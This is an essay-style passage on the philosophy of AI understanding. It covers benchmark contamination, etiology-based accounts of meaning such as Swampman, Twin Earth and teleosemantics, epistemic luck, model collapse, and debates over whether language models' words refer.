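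Irrelevant information has a bigger effect. For *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) wrote sixty graduate-level economics problems and kept them private so that models couldn't have trained on them. Each problem had a second version with an extra passage, typically 37 words long, that looked relevant but didn't change the answer. Thirty-eight models answered every version five times, with and without a request to explain. The extra passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points on average, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it. Asking for an explanation improved accuracy by about 6 points but didn't reduce the drop caused by the passage. The models also tended to rate the problems as easier when the passage was included.

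Models that reason by default lost as much as models with no reasoning mode. By contrast, *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) found that reasoning models did better than most others on questions about what people believe and intend. The difference was largest on a benchmark where models get credit only if they answer every question of a given type correctly. Reasoning seems to make models more robust to some changes and not to others, which is another reason to specify the range before attributing an ability. Akimitsu's average covers models of very different strength, including the 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4, so we can't infer from it how much the best current models would lose.

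### Contaminated tests

A test is contaminated when its questions or answers were in the model's training data. The model may then get full marks from memory, so its score is poor evidence of how it would do on other questions.

This has happened to SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test. The research group Epoch AI explains in *SWE-bench Verified* that the test's problems come from 12 public projects, so the fixes are public too. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI, which released this version of the benchmark, recommended replacing it. OpenAI compares the contamination to giving students the questions and answers before an exam.

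The benchmark also had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI audited 27.6% of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found such tests in at least 59.4% of these, or at least 82 problems. Faulty tests lower a model's score and contamination raises it, so it was hard to tell how much of the best score's rise from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months reflected better programming.

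Chen and colleagues connect such problems to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Developers can weaken a benchmark without copying any answers, by optimising their models for its style of question. Keeping the questions private, as Akimitsu did, helps prevent copying but not this kind of optimisation.

The clearest way to rule out memorised answers is to give a model a problem that nobody has solved. If a model proves a conjecture that had no known proof, it can't have memorised the proof.

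On an ability-based account, such a proof would be strong evidence that the model understood a good deal about the subject. But it would be only one success, and people are more likely to hear about a model's successes than its failures. To estimate how reliably the model can solve open problems, we would also need to know how many others it had tried.

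## Etiology-based requirements and the history they demand

If a model's training data contained the answers to a test, that history changes what a high score is evidence for. History has a larger role under an etiology-based requirement, under which understanding a target consists partly in having the right causal connection to it. Two systems with the same internal structure and abilities could then differ in whether they understand the target.

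Chen and colleagues treat this causal connection only as an addition to a model or an ability, and they know of nobody who has developed it into a general account of understanding. It would be a poor account by itself, because a hard drive full of strawberry photographs is closely causally connected to strawberries but understands nothing about them. Similarly, someone who studied Chinese for years and then lost the language through a brain injury still has that history but no longer understands Chinese.

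A defender might reply that the hard drive lacks the *right* history because it never learned anything. But learning about strawberries means acquiring a model of them or abilities concerning them, so this reply relies on one of the other two accounts.

### What class 949 is about

Chen and colleagues' main example is an image classifier, trained on a large collection of labelled photographs called ImageNet, that sorts a picture into "class 949". Someone with a model-based account would ask which features of the picture lead to this output, and someone with an ability-based account would ask which pictures get it. Someone with an etiology-based account would ask what the training photographs for class 949 showed and what the people who labelled them were referring to, and the answer to both questions is strawberries.

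History also provides a standard for what counts as an error. Suppose the classifier puts a wax strawberry in class 949. We can't tell from its behaviour alone whether it is a slightly unreliable detector of strawberries or a perfect detector of things that look like strawberries. If its history makes class 949 about strawberries, then putting the wax one there is a mistake.

The photographs alone may not determine whether the label means "strawberry" or "ripe strawberry", because both would fit if every photograph showed ripe red fruit. The labellers' word also covers unripe strawberries, so the connection through the labellers can rule out the narrower meaning when the connection through the photographs can't.

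### Names, ants and water

The idea that history determines what something is about comes from the philosophy of language. In Saul Kripke's account of names, people give someone a name, others pick it up from them, and each new speaker means to use it for the same person. "Napoleon" refers to Napoleon because a chain of speakers leads back to him, even when the speaker can't describe him correctly.

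Kripke's example is the logician Kurt Gödel. Many people know only that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Suppose a man called Schmidt found the proof and Gödel stole it. The description these people associate with Gödel would then fit Schmidt, but they would still be referring to Gödel when they used his name.

Hilary Putnam gave two further examples. In one, an ant crawling across sand happens to trace a line that looks like Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and has no intention of drawing him, so Putnam denies that the line represents him. This is another reason to deny that matching structure is enough for representation.

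The other example is Twin Earth, a planet exactly like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is XYZ, a different compound that looks and tastes like water. In 1750, when no one could yet tell the two liquids apart, a person on Earth and their double on Twin Earth could have had the same thoughts running through their heads (ignoring the water in their bodies). But Putnam argues that the Earth person's word "water" referred to H₂O and the double's to XYZ, because those were the liquids each community had dealt with. The same could be true of two image classifiers with identical weights, one trained on photographs of water and the other on indistinguishable photographs of XYZ.

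### What a state was selected to represent

Teleological theories extend this from words to mental states by appealing to functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains why a simpler causal theory fails. If a state represented whatever caused it, then crumpled paper that someone mistook for a cat would be part of what their cat representation stands for, and misrepresentation would be impossible. Functions leave room for error because a thing can fail to perform its function. A heart that can't pump blood still has the function of pumping it, because natural selection favoured hearts for doing so.

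Fred Dretske's version starts from indication. A doorbell indicates that someone is at the door if, in the local conditions, it rings only when someone is there. It would stop indicating this if people started making doorbells out of nuts and squirrels rang them. For Dretske, a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating, and it can acquire that function through evolution or learning.

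Ruth Millikan looks instead at the systems that use a representation. Frogs snap at any small, dark, moving thing. This helped their ancestors only when the thing was food, so on Millikan's theory the visual state that triggers the snap represents food, and a frog that snaps at a pellet has misrepresented it. Other teleological theorists think the state represents small, dark, moving things, because the visual system evolved to respond to them. On their view, the frog hasn't misrepresented anything. So people can agree completely about a system's history and still disagree about what its states represent.

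Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that training a neural network is also a kind of selection, because it retains the weights that reduce prediction errors. Training adjusts the weights in a chosen direction, whereas mutations are random, but Goldstein and Levinstein think this difference doesn't matter to the theory. Both training and natural selection give a standard for when a system is working as it should.

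The dispute about the frog then comes up again for class 949. Training rewarded the classifier for matching the labels, even where a labeller had mistaken a wax strawberry for a real one. Its function could therefore be to detect strawberries or to predict what labellers would say. On Millikan's approach, which of these it is depends on who has used the output. If a fruit company kept the classifier because it sorted strawberries correctly, that is a good reason to say that class 949 represents strawberries.

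### Swampman and the chance-made network

In 1987, the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he is standing nearby. It reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into his exact physical replica. The replica, which he calls Swampman, walks to Davidson's house, greets Davidson's friends and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody notices a difference. But Davidson holds that Swampman can't recognise the friends, because he has never met them, and that he means nothing by the sounds he makes and has no thoughts.

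In *On Swampkinds*, Millikan (1996) notes that she had described a similar double in 1984. Davidson was concerned that Swampman had never learned anything, while Millikan was concerned that he had no evolutionary history, so nothing in his head had the function of forming beliefs.

The tram program LOOP provides a more realistic version. Someone who filled in its 16-bit table of transitions by flipping a coin would get exactly LOOP once in 65,536 attempts, on average. That table would match the tram line perfectly, although no fact about trams had influenced it. If the person instead tested thousands of random tables against the real line and kept the one that worked, that table would have a relevant history, because they selected it for matching the line.

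A large network with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each contains 128 billion bits, so the chance of producing it with coin flips is one in a number about 38.5 billion digits long. If this did happen, the resulting network would give the same answers as the trained one, and every probe and intervention would produce the same result on both. We could tell them apart only by using records of how each came about.

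Many people find it obvious that Swampman thinks. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* describes an informal survey of philosophers who want a scientific account of the mind, in which this case was their main obstacle to accepting teleological theories. One argument on their side is that scientists should classify things by what they can cause, and Swampman's brain can cause whatever Davidson's could. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that biologists don't classify this way, since the kidneys of someone on dialysis are still kidneys even though they can't do what kidneys do.

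Another argument concerns consciousness. If experience depends only on the current state of the body, Swampman experiences red whenever Davidson would have. It then seems to him that something is red, which looks like a mental state about something. Dretske avoided this conclusion by denying that Swampman has experiences, but many people will find that denial harder to believe than the original claim.

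Defenders of teleological theories compare Swampman's apparent thoughts to XYZ, an imagined liquid that looks like water but isn't H2O. Someone in 1750 would have called XYZ "water" and been wrong, because water has a chemical nature that they didn't know about. Thought may similarly turn out to have a historical nature, in which case our first reaction that Swampman thinks isn't evidence against the theory. The comparison shows how that reaction could be mistaken, but evidence that thought *is* historical must come from elsewhere, such as the theory's success with ordinary people and animals.

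Dretske also tried to weaken the reaction itself. He imagined that a storm in a junkyard produces a duplicate of his old Toyota Tercel, except that the "gas gauge" doesn't move when the amount of gas changes. Nobody designed this gauge to measure anything, so it isn't failing to do anything, even though we might want to call it broken.

Millikan's argument is more direct. Anyone who says that Swampman's word "wife" refers to Davidson's wife because of how he would respond to her must specify the circumstances. Actual encounters are a poor guide, because he might mistake her sister for her and never find out. Merely possible encounters are no better unless something restricts them, since in some of them she wears a perfect disguise or a lookalike moves to town. Appealing to "normal conditions" doesn't settle the matter either, because these vary with training. Millikan, for example, can tell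 a viola from a violin by sight up close, but not from 30 feet away. She concludes that only history can determine which circumstances count.

She puts the burden of proof on her opponents, which she admits is not the best way to argue. Her argument is more convincing for words that refer to particular people and things than for general concepts. It is also hard to see what the chance-made table lacks as a model of loops in general, even if nothing makes it a model of this tram line.

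*Why Swampman would not even get as far as thinking it was Davidson* also argues that the thought experiment itself fails because some of its details are not taken into account, above all that Swampman appears suddenly and in a different place from Davidson. Millikan adds, partly as a joke, that one physically possible way to make him, running a body's decay in reverse, would produce a man whose digestion ran backwards. These problems don't affect the coin-flip version of LOOP, which anyone could make.

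### Alex and Alex B.

Swampman has no relevant history, but a system can also have a history with one thing and not with another just like it. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient, Alex, over many sessions. It has never met another woman, Alex B., who is so similar that the same sessions with her would have left the system in exactly the same internal state. If it seems right to say that the therapist understands Alex but not Alex B., the reason must lie in its history.

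Suppose Alex B. takes Alex's next appointment. The therapist's advice would suit her just as well. But if it began with "Last week you told me about your sister", that statement would be false, even if Alex B. has a sister and the same worries about her. The same output would have been true if Alex had been there.

On a purely ability-based account, the therapist understands both women equally well because she can help them equally well. A defender of this account can still explain why we hesitate to agree. We normally expect someone who understands a person to have learned about that person and to be able to keep track of them. Alex and Alex B. will probably become less alike, and only Alex's sessions will keep the therapist's model up to date. This will eventually affect what the therapist can do for each of them, but it doesn't yet.

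### Two claims about history

The example of Alex supports only one of two claims that are easy to confuse:

- *History fixes the target.* Given that a system understands something, its history helps determine what.
- *History fixes whether there is any understanding.* A system without the right history understands nothing, whatever its structure and abilities.

The Twin Earth and Alex cases support the claim about the target. The therapist clearly has something that could count as understanding, and the question is whom it understands. Support for the stronger claim has to come from Swampman or the chance-made network, and reactions to those cases are much more divided.

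An argument for the stronger claim runs as follows.

1. Whatever understands must understand something.
2. Only history can make an internal state or an ability be about something.
3. A chance-made network has no relevant history.
4. So a chance-made network understands nothing.

The second premise is the weak one. Even if history is needed to choose between two indistinguishable patients, it may not be needed everywhere. Mathematics is the clearest problem, because the number 113 never caused anything and so can't have caused the abilities of the small network that adds modulo 113. The network may be connected to addition through the people who wrote its training examples, but a copy made by chance would carry out the same procedure and get the same sums right without that connection. It isn't obvious what more there is to understand about addition.

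An etiology-based requirement is therefore most plausible for particular people, places and things, and perhaps for substances like water, and least plausible for abstract structures. Chen and colleagues allow for targets outside the physical world. If an agent learns the names of objects in a virtual environment, it needs contact with those virtual objects.

### Understanding and luck

Someone can also have beliefs that are clearly about the right thing but are true only by luck. Philosophers debate whether such a person understands, mostly without mentioning Swampman. They generally agree that this kind of luck rules out *knowledge*. If a stopped watch happens to show the right time, someone who looks at it has a true belief but doesn't know what time it is.

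Jonathan Kvanvig argues that understanding depends on how true beliefs fit together inside the mind, not on where they came from. His example is a reader who can correctly answer any question about why the Comanche dominated the southern plains of North America. Most of the available history books were wrong, and the reader happened to pick up an accurate one. Kvanvig thinks the reader lacks knowledge, because they could so easily have been misled, but still understands why the Comanche were dominant.

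Stephen Grimm disagrees. He describes Becky, who sees a blacksmith hit a chestnut on an anvil and concludes that the blow shattered it. Normally the anvil is so hot that the chestnut would burst anyway, and the blacksmith times his swing to coincide with the burst. This time the anvil is cold, so Becky is right. Grimm judges that she neither knows nor understands why the chestnut shattered.

Duncan Pritchard takes a middle position. In his example, a man comes home to find his house on fire and asks someone in a firefighter's uniform what happened. The person correctly says that the wiring was faulty. In one version, this person is on the way to a costume party and is only guessing. In the other, the person is a real firefighter, but everyone else nearby is in costume and would have given a wrong answer. Pritchard thinks the man lacks knowledge in both versions, but that in the second he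 understands why the house burned. On this view, the man's understanding depends on whether the person he actually asked was a good source, even if he could easily have asked a bad one.

Alison Hills agrees with Kvanvig that someone can understand why something happened without knowing why, which fits her ability-based view. If the homeowner can explain how faulty wiring causes fires and apply the explanation to other houses, he has these abilities no matter whom he asked. But abilities may not always be immune to luck. *Epistemic Luck, Knowledge-How, and Intentional Action* (Pavese, Henne and Beddor 2023) describes cases in which luck seems to undermine knowing *how* to do something, and reports experiments that support this judgement.

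### What ordinary people say about lucky cases

Kvanvig and Grimm both rely on their intuitions about their examples. Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo (2018), in *Folk Attributions of Understanding*, tested whether other people share those intuitions. They recruited US adults online, gave them short stories, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with sentences such as "Becky understands why the chestnut exploded".

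In the first experiment, 154 people each read one of four stories about Becky and rated either what she "knows" or what she "understands". In the *lucky environment* story, the blacksmith usually swings just after the heat has burst the chestnut, but this time he swings slightly early and the hammer bursts it. In the *hallucination* story, Becky has eaten a hallucinogenic plant, and her hallucination happens to match what is happening. In the other two stories, she has an ordinary true belief in one and an ordinary false belief in the other.

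Ratings were as high for the lucky environment as for the ordinary true belief, near the middle of the scale for the hallucination, and near the bottom for the false belief. "Knows" and "understands" got very similar ratings in every story. In a follow-up about understanding and knowing *that* the hammer burst the chestnut, the lucky environment averaged 6.50 for "understands" and 6.62 for "knows", and the hallucination averaged 4.33 and 4.22.

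Later experiments used Kvanvig's own examples. In one, lightning in a swamp produces a man named Richard who can correctly explain Mercury's orbit. In others, Rebecca learns about the Comanche from a book.

| Story | Source of luck | Effect on ratings of "understands" |
|---|---|---|
| Becky, lucky environment | She would usually have been wrong | None detected |
| Becky, hallucination | Her experience matches events by chance | Fell to about the midpoint |
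| Richard | Lightning formed his beliefs | Small drop |
| Rebecca, lucky library | She nearly took an inaccurate book | None detected |
| Rebecca, hallucinating author | The author's hallucinations happened to be true | Clear drop |

These results are a problem for both Grimm and Kvanvig. Unlike Grimm, participants didn't withhold "understands" from someone who had merely been lucky to find a good source. Contrary to Kvanvig's view, they never treated luck as worse for knowledge than for understanding. In the story of the hallucinating author, luck significantly lowered every rating except the one for the sentence that Rebecca "knows the history" of Comanche dominance. Pritchard's view fits the ratings for understanding fairly well, but he would have expected much lower ratings for knowledge in the lucky environment and the lucky library.

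In both Comanche experiments, people were somewhat more willing to say that Rebecca knows than that she understands, even when she wasn't lucky. The same researchers' *Depth and deference* (2015) suggests that this is because people expect a deeper explanation from someone who "understands".

A large share of participants failed the comprehension questions, including 132 in the first experiment, and Wilkenfeld and colleagues excluded them from the main analyses. They found the same pattern when they included these participants, though some results for the hallucinating author were no longer statistically significant.

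The Richard experiment doesn't settle the dispute about Swampman. Participants read that Richard has beliefs about Mercury, which is what Davidson denies. The experiment therefore tests whether lucky beliefs can amount to understanding, not whether a creature without a history can have beliefs. All of the stories are also about people or a humanlike replica. Participants might care more about origins when judging a machine, since they have less reason to assume that it has the other things that normally come with understanding.

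### Closer and more distant connections

A connection to a target can be stronger or weaker, so an etiology-based requirement allows for degrees. Chen and colleagues suggest that understanding may be deeper when the connections are more numerous, more direct or more accurate. A system that has learned about strawberries from pictures and text might then understand them better than one that has learned from text alone. (Whether text alone gives a language model any suitable connection is a question in its own right.)

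In distillation, developers train one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. In one experiment in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained a student on images of handwritten digits with every 3 removed. After they adjusted one setting that controlled how readily it answered "3", the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned about 3s from the teacher's outputs for other digits, such as an 8 to which the teacher assigned a small probability of being a 3.

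The student's connection to 3s ran entirely through the teacher. Information theory limits what such a connection can carry. Let z be some fact about the world, let Y be everything the student receives in training, and let W be the student's weights. If Y is the student's only contact with z, then

I(z, W) ≤ I(z, Y)

so the student can't retain more information about z than its training data contains. It may retain less, and the losses can build up along a chain of students that each learn from the one before.

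This gives a good reason to care about long chains, but only insofar as they reduce accuracy. If a student has lost nothing that matters, its model is as good as its teacher's and its abilities are the same. It would be odd to say that it understands less only because it learned indirectly. People learn most of what they know about volcanoes from teachers and books, and a geologist's pupil might understand volcanoes better than someone who lives on one.

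Synthetic data, which is training data generated by a model, raises a similar issue. Chen and colleagues point out that it can improve a system's performance while weakening its link to the real world. For example, training the AI therapist on thousands of conversations with invented patients could make it better at using what it had already learned about people. But any errors about anxiety in the generating model would be carried into the invented patients too.

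Developers can restore part of the link by checking synthetic data against something outside the model, for example by running the programs it writes and keeping only those that work. For some targets there is no link to weaken, because the system is in direct contact with the target. A chess program that learns by playing against itself makes all of its own data, but every game is played and scored under the rules of chess.

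If models repeatedly learn from other models' output without such checks, their performance may get worse. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) call this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, trained the next model on text that the first had generated, and so on. Given a passage about old church architecture, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The decline was minor when each generation also trained on 10% of the original data.

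Rare cases tend to disappear first. Suppose that one in 1,000 descriptions of strawberries mentions a white variety. A model learns these frequencies perfectly and generates 1,000 descriptions for its successor. The chance that none of them mentions a white strawberry is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

If that happens, the successor has no way to learn that white strawberries exist, and neither do any later models in the chain. Real models also make errors in learning the frequencies, which speeds up the process. Here the loss of connection and the loss of ability occur together, so people with different accounts of understanding can agree that something has gone wrong.

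Later work suggests that collapse depends heavily on whether synthetic data *replaces* real data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, analysed a simple statistical model. With replacement, its error after k generations was k times the error of the first. When each generation's data was instead added to everything that came before, including the original real data, the error was at most

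1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²

times that of the first. This sum never exceeds 1.65, however many generations there are. Their experiments with networks that generated text, images and molecular structures also showed collapse under replacement but not when the data accumulated.

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) is less reassuring. It finds that, in a similar simplified model, even one synthetic example per 1,000 can eventually stop larger training sets from improving performance. The two results are compatible, since an error that stays bounded can still stop shrinking. Keeping the original data preserves some connection to the world, but it doesn't fully make up for the errors in the synthetic data.

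## Whether training on text gives a language model the right history

A language model trained only on text has had no direct contact with strawberries, patients or anything else the text describes. It is connected to them only through the people who wrote about them. Anyone who adds an etiology-based requirement to their account of understanding has to decide whether this indirect connection is enough.

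### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), argue that training on text alone isn't enough for a language model to learn meaning. They imagine two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and never sees the islands, but it learns to predict B's replies accurately. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

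The octopus does well while A chats about daily life. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus can't follow them, because it has never connected the words "rope" and "coconut" with ropes and coconuts. It gets by with "Cool idea, great job!", which B often said. Then a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, and the octopus has no useful answer.

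Bender and Koller call the observable side of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, its *form*. They define meaning as a relation

M ⊆ E × I

which pairs expressions (E) with the communicative intents (I) that people can use them to convey. "Open the window!", for example, goes with wanting the listener to open a window. To understand an expression is to work out the intent behind it. The argument then runs as follows.

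1. Meaning relates expressions to something outside language.
2. A system understands an expression only if it can work out what a speaker would use it to convey.
3. Training on text prediction supplies only expressions.
4. Expressions alone don't contain enough information to work out how they relate to things outside language.
5. So a system with no other training can't learn meaning, and doesn't understand language.

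More text would make no difference, since there is no limit on how long the octopus can listen. But the conclusion applies only to systems trained solely to predict text. Bender and Koller accept that photographs, or records of whether a conversation succeeded, could supply some of what is missing.

The fourth premise needs the most defence, and a small example shows what is right about it. Suppose the octopus intercepts thousands of messages about the four-stop tram loop, in a language it doesn't know. It could work out that four words behave like places in a loop and two others like steps in opposite directions. There are 24 ways to match the four names with the four stops. The loop structure rules out 16 but leaves 8, because any of the names could belong to Airport and the names could run round the loop in either direction. More messages about journeys wouldn't reduce the 8. They also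 wouldn't reveal that the loop consists of tram stops, since messages about the four seasons could follow the same pattern.

Text can supply a lot of structure without showing what has that structure. For example, Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of Othello moves, and it recovered the state of the board from them. But nothing in those lists distinguishes discs on a board from anything else that changes in the same way.

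The premise is less secure where text contains both sides of the relation. Bender and Koller also imagine a model that trains on Java programs, without any information about what the programs do, and then has to run one. They concede that public code includes unit tests, which state what output a program should give for a certain input, but reply that only a learner whose developers had equipped it to recognise such tests could benefit. That condition seems unnecessary, because a model that predicts the expected value in a test is predicting what the program returns, whether or not anyone has equipped it to recognise tests.

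Bender and Koller also predicted that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive conversational test. When they sent the bear message to GPT-2, it answered "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots handle such requests well, but they aren't a clean test of the prediction because they have had other kinds of training too. The prediction rested partly on the claim that the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. That claim now looks weak, because the small network that adds by rotation shows that training can produce a general procedure instead.

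In a later paper, quoted by Grzankowski and colleagues, Bender and others make a different objection. They argue that a model's text "is not grounded in communicative intent", because the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener". On this view, the text seems meaningful only because readers supply the meaning. More informative training data would not answer this objection unless it also gave the model something like an intention to communicate.

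### Words that come with a history

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) deny that a model's input is mere form. They draw on externalism, Kripke and Putnam's view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind.

In their example, ants crossing the sand at a picnic happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". At the same time, your friend Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts you the same sentence. Luke has said something false about the mathematician Peano, since Gödel proved this, but the ants have said nothing about anyone. Luke has read only one sentence about Peano, which was wrong, and he couldn't tell Peano from Gödel. His word "Peano" still refers to Peano because he got it from people whose use of it leads back to Peano.

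A model trained on the sentence that Luke read got the word from the same people he did. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that the central question is whether the model belongs to those people's linguistic community, and that experience of Peano doesn't matter. They don't claim to settle this, but they think a chatbot's ordinary use of language is some reason to think it does belong.

Mandelkern and Linzen's argument does not refute Bender and Koller's fourth premise. As Mandelkern and Linzen point out, they ask whether a system's words *have* a relation to the world, whereas Bender and Koller ask whether the system can *learn* what that relation is. Luke can't work out who Peano was from one false sentence, but his use of the name still refers to Peano.

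A sceptic can accept all this about Luke but doubt that it generalises. Luke borrows one name, and he already knows from experience what people are. Borrowing might work for any single word without working for every word at once. In Mandelkern and Linzen's last thought experiment, Izzy has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber, where his only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and sends messages. He gradually learns to write things like "Get me out of here!" and the sentence about Peano. Most people would presumably say that he refers to Peano, although he has borrowed every word. But Izzy is a human being who wants to get out, so they may say this because he has a mind like ours, rather than because of the history of his words.

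### Following "Napoleon" from the man to the output

When a language model writes "Napoleon", a chain of the kind Kripke described links the man to the output in four stages.

1. In 1769, a couple in Corsica name their baby son. People who know him use the name, and others learn it from them.
2. Writers who never met him use the name in newspapers, histories and web pages, intending to write about the same man.
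3. Developers train a model on some of those pages. Each time the name comes next, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make it more probable in that context, such as after "At Waterloo, Wellington defeated".
4. A user asks who lost at Waterloo. The weights give the name a high probability, and it appears in the answer.

Each stage depends causally on the one before. If writers had always called Napoleon "Bonaparte", the model would too. People also rely on the second stage, so it is not a special problem for machines. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) lists Napoleon, electrons and black holes among the things that speakers can refer to without having perceived them.

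The dispute is about the third stage, because Kripke's chain depends on each new speaker *intending* to keep the name's reference. If Kripke heard "Napoleon" and gave the name to his pet aardvark, he would not be continuing the chain. It is unclear whether a model can have this intention.

Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, assumes that a language model can't intend to use a name as earlier speakers did, and argues that this doesn't matter. The intention serves to keep later uses of a name in line with earlier ones. Once a person has learned a name, they need only *lack* the intention to use it differently, since people say familiar names without thinking about where they got them. Koch argues that a model doesn't need the intention even at the learning stage, because developers design models to use words as the training texts use them. *Reference without intentions in large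 language models* (2025) also starts from Kripke's criticism of the theory that a name refers to whatever fits the speaker's description. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, Patrick Butlin argued that externalism supports reference for chatbots but not for language models. If Butlin is right, the verdict depends on whether S is the chatbot or the model inside it.

Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, objects that Koch's claim about design is needlessly controversial. Models process words as lists of numbers, and they can't see a red beach ball or apologise, so they don't use words in exactly the way people do. Koch replies in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* that keeping a name's reference requires neither the same mechanism nor the same abilities. Someone who couldn't apologise could still refer to Napoleon.

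That answer seems right, but the aardvark example still raises some difficulty. If a user says their aardvark is named Napoleon and asks what Napoleon eats, a good chatbot will answer about the aardvark. Koch accepts that a model can take over a name from a message for the length of a chat. The design therefore makes the model follow whatever use the context calls for, rather than tying it to its training texts. This still provides continuity, but with the user.

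Context also has to separate the different uses of a name in the training texts. "Napoleon" is also the pig who takes over in George Orwell's *Animal Farm*, and in one of Bender and Koller's examples, a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", meaning a pose with one hand inside the coat. If a model writes that Napoleon drove Snowball off the farm, the passages that made this sentence probable are mostly about the pig, so on a causal account the sentence can be about the pig too. If the model adds that he died on Saint Helena, as the emperor did, no single causal chain explains its use of the name, and there may be no fact about which Napoleon the name refers to. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that models may refer less determinately than people because models learn from many communities at once, but note that people also do this on a smaller scale.

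### Perception and intention

Some critics think that no chain of text could be enough without perception and action. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called this difficulty the *symbol grounding problem*. Someone who knows no Chinese and looks up a word in a Chinese dictionary finds only more Chinese words, and looking those up doesn't help. Definitions become useful only once they have connected some of the words directly with things. A person who can recognise horses and stripes can then learn "zebra" from a definition, without having seen a zebra.

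A grounding requirement on reference has to be weak enough to allow for ordinary ignorance. Mandelkern and Linzen use Putnam's example of a speaker who can't tell elms from beeches. If the speaker points at an elm and says "This is a beech", they have said something false, so their word "beech" must refer to beeches. It does so because the speaker relies on tree experts. The requirement might therefore apply to the whole community, in which case a model's training texts would satisfy it, or to each speaker's basic vocabulary, in which case they would not.

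Bender and Koller support the stricter version with evidence about children. Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it. Toddlers learned a label from someone who was attending to the same object, but not from someone speaking behind a screen. These findings show that children need more than exposure to language. They provide much less evidence about what a system trained on far more text could learn.

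Other critics argue that a speaker needs the right intentions to refer. Mandelkern and Linzen separate a thick and a thin version of this requirement. The thick version requires Luke to intend to refer to whoever fits his beliefs about Peano, but then his word would refer to Gödel. The thin version requires him to intend, perhaps only implicitly, to refer to whoever the name refers to in his community. Young children plausibly do this and ants don't. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether language models can.

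*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) accepts externalism but maintains that intentions still help determine reference. Someone can intend to refer to a thing without knowing anything about its nature, so Luke's ignorance doesn't show that he lacks the intention. Externalism implies that reference doesn't require accurate beliefs, but a further argument is needed to show that it doesn't require intentions either.

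Koch treats design as a substitute for a speaker's intention, but only for the intention to keep a name's reference. Green proposes instead that a model uses real words, with their usual meanings, if it produces them in a way that is sensitive to grammar. Koch replies that a speaker must also *intend* to produce words of that language, since a cough that sounds like "go" isn't the word "go". But it is hard to see why design can't also replace the intention to speak English, because developers build models to produce English as much as they build them to use "Napoleon" for Napoleon.

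One can also question the link between meaning and communicative intention, an idea due largely to the philosopher Paul Grice. Strawson (2018), in *Language without communication intention*, argues that a language could flourish in a community where nobody had such intentions, although meaning would still depend on psychology in other ways. Another reply is that Grice's account requires more than ordinary speakers do when they communicate, and that once we lower the standard, we have no good reason to deny that models meet it. The first part of this reply is more convincing than the second, because lacking a reason to deny that models have intentions is not evidence that they do.

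Evidence of that kind would have to come from studying models. According to the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Iwan Williams*, Williams examined several case studies for signs of planning, of commitment and of states that direct behaviour. He concluded that current models resemble systems with intentions in some respects but not in others.

### Names that a model makes up

Inherited reference can't explain how a name refers to something if no human writer ever used that name. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, develop this problem for the view that language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions and are tools for passing on information, like libraries and photocopiers.

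On that view, any meaning in a model's text must be *derivative*. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet, and it still does on a photocopy, even if the page blew into the copier by accident. But a model's sentences are often new, so copying can't fully explain their meaning. Lederman and Mahowald imagine a simple program that replaces names at random and turns "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Plato was born in 1564". The result is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the structure of its input. A program that picks single words at random might produce a sensible sentence by luck, but the sentence as a whole would mean nothing.

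They suggest a rough test for whether a text generator passes on a property of its training data. The generator should reliably produce text with the property when the data has it, and text without the property when the data lacks it. The relevant property is intelligibility, meaning that someone could understand the text as English. A language model trained on intelligible text mostly produces intelligible text, and one trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. So a model's new sentences can be meaningful even if the model has no intentions.

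Names that a model coins are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure and describe them under a new name. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who criticised the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but if nobody had used it for him before, no chain of earlier uses connects it to him. A model can also draw a picture with typed characters and name its parts, which didn't exist until the model drew them.

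If the reference is still derivative, it must come from someone's intentions. Lederman and Mahowald consider four possible sources.

| Whose intentions | How they might help | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| People who rate the model's answers | Their feedback brings the model into line with human goals | Models without such feedback could probably do the task well enough too |
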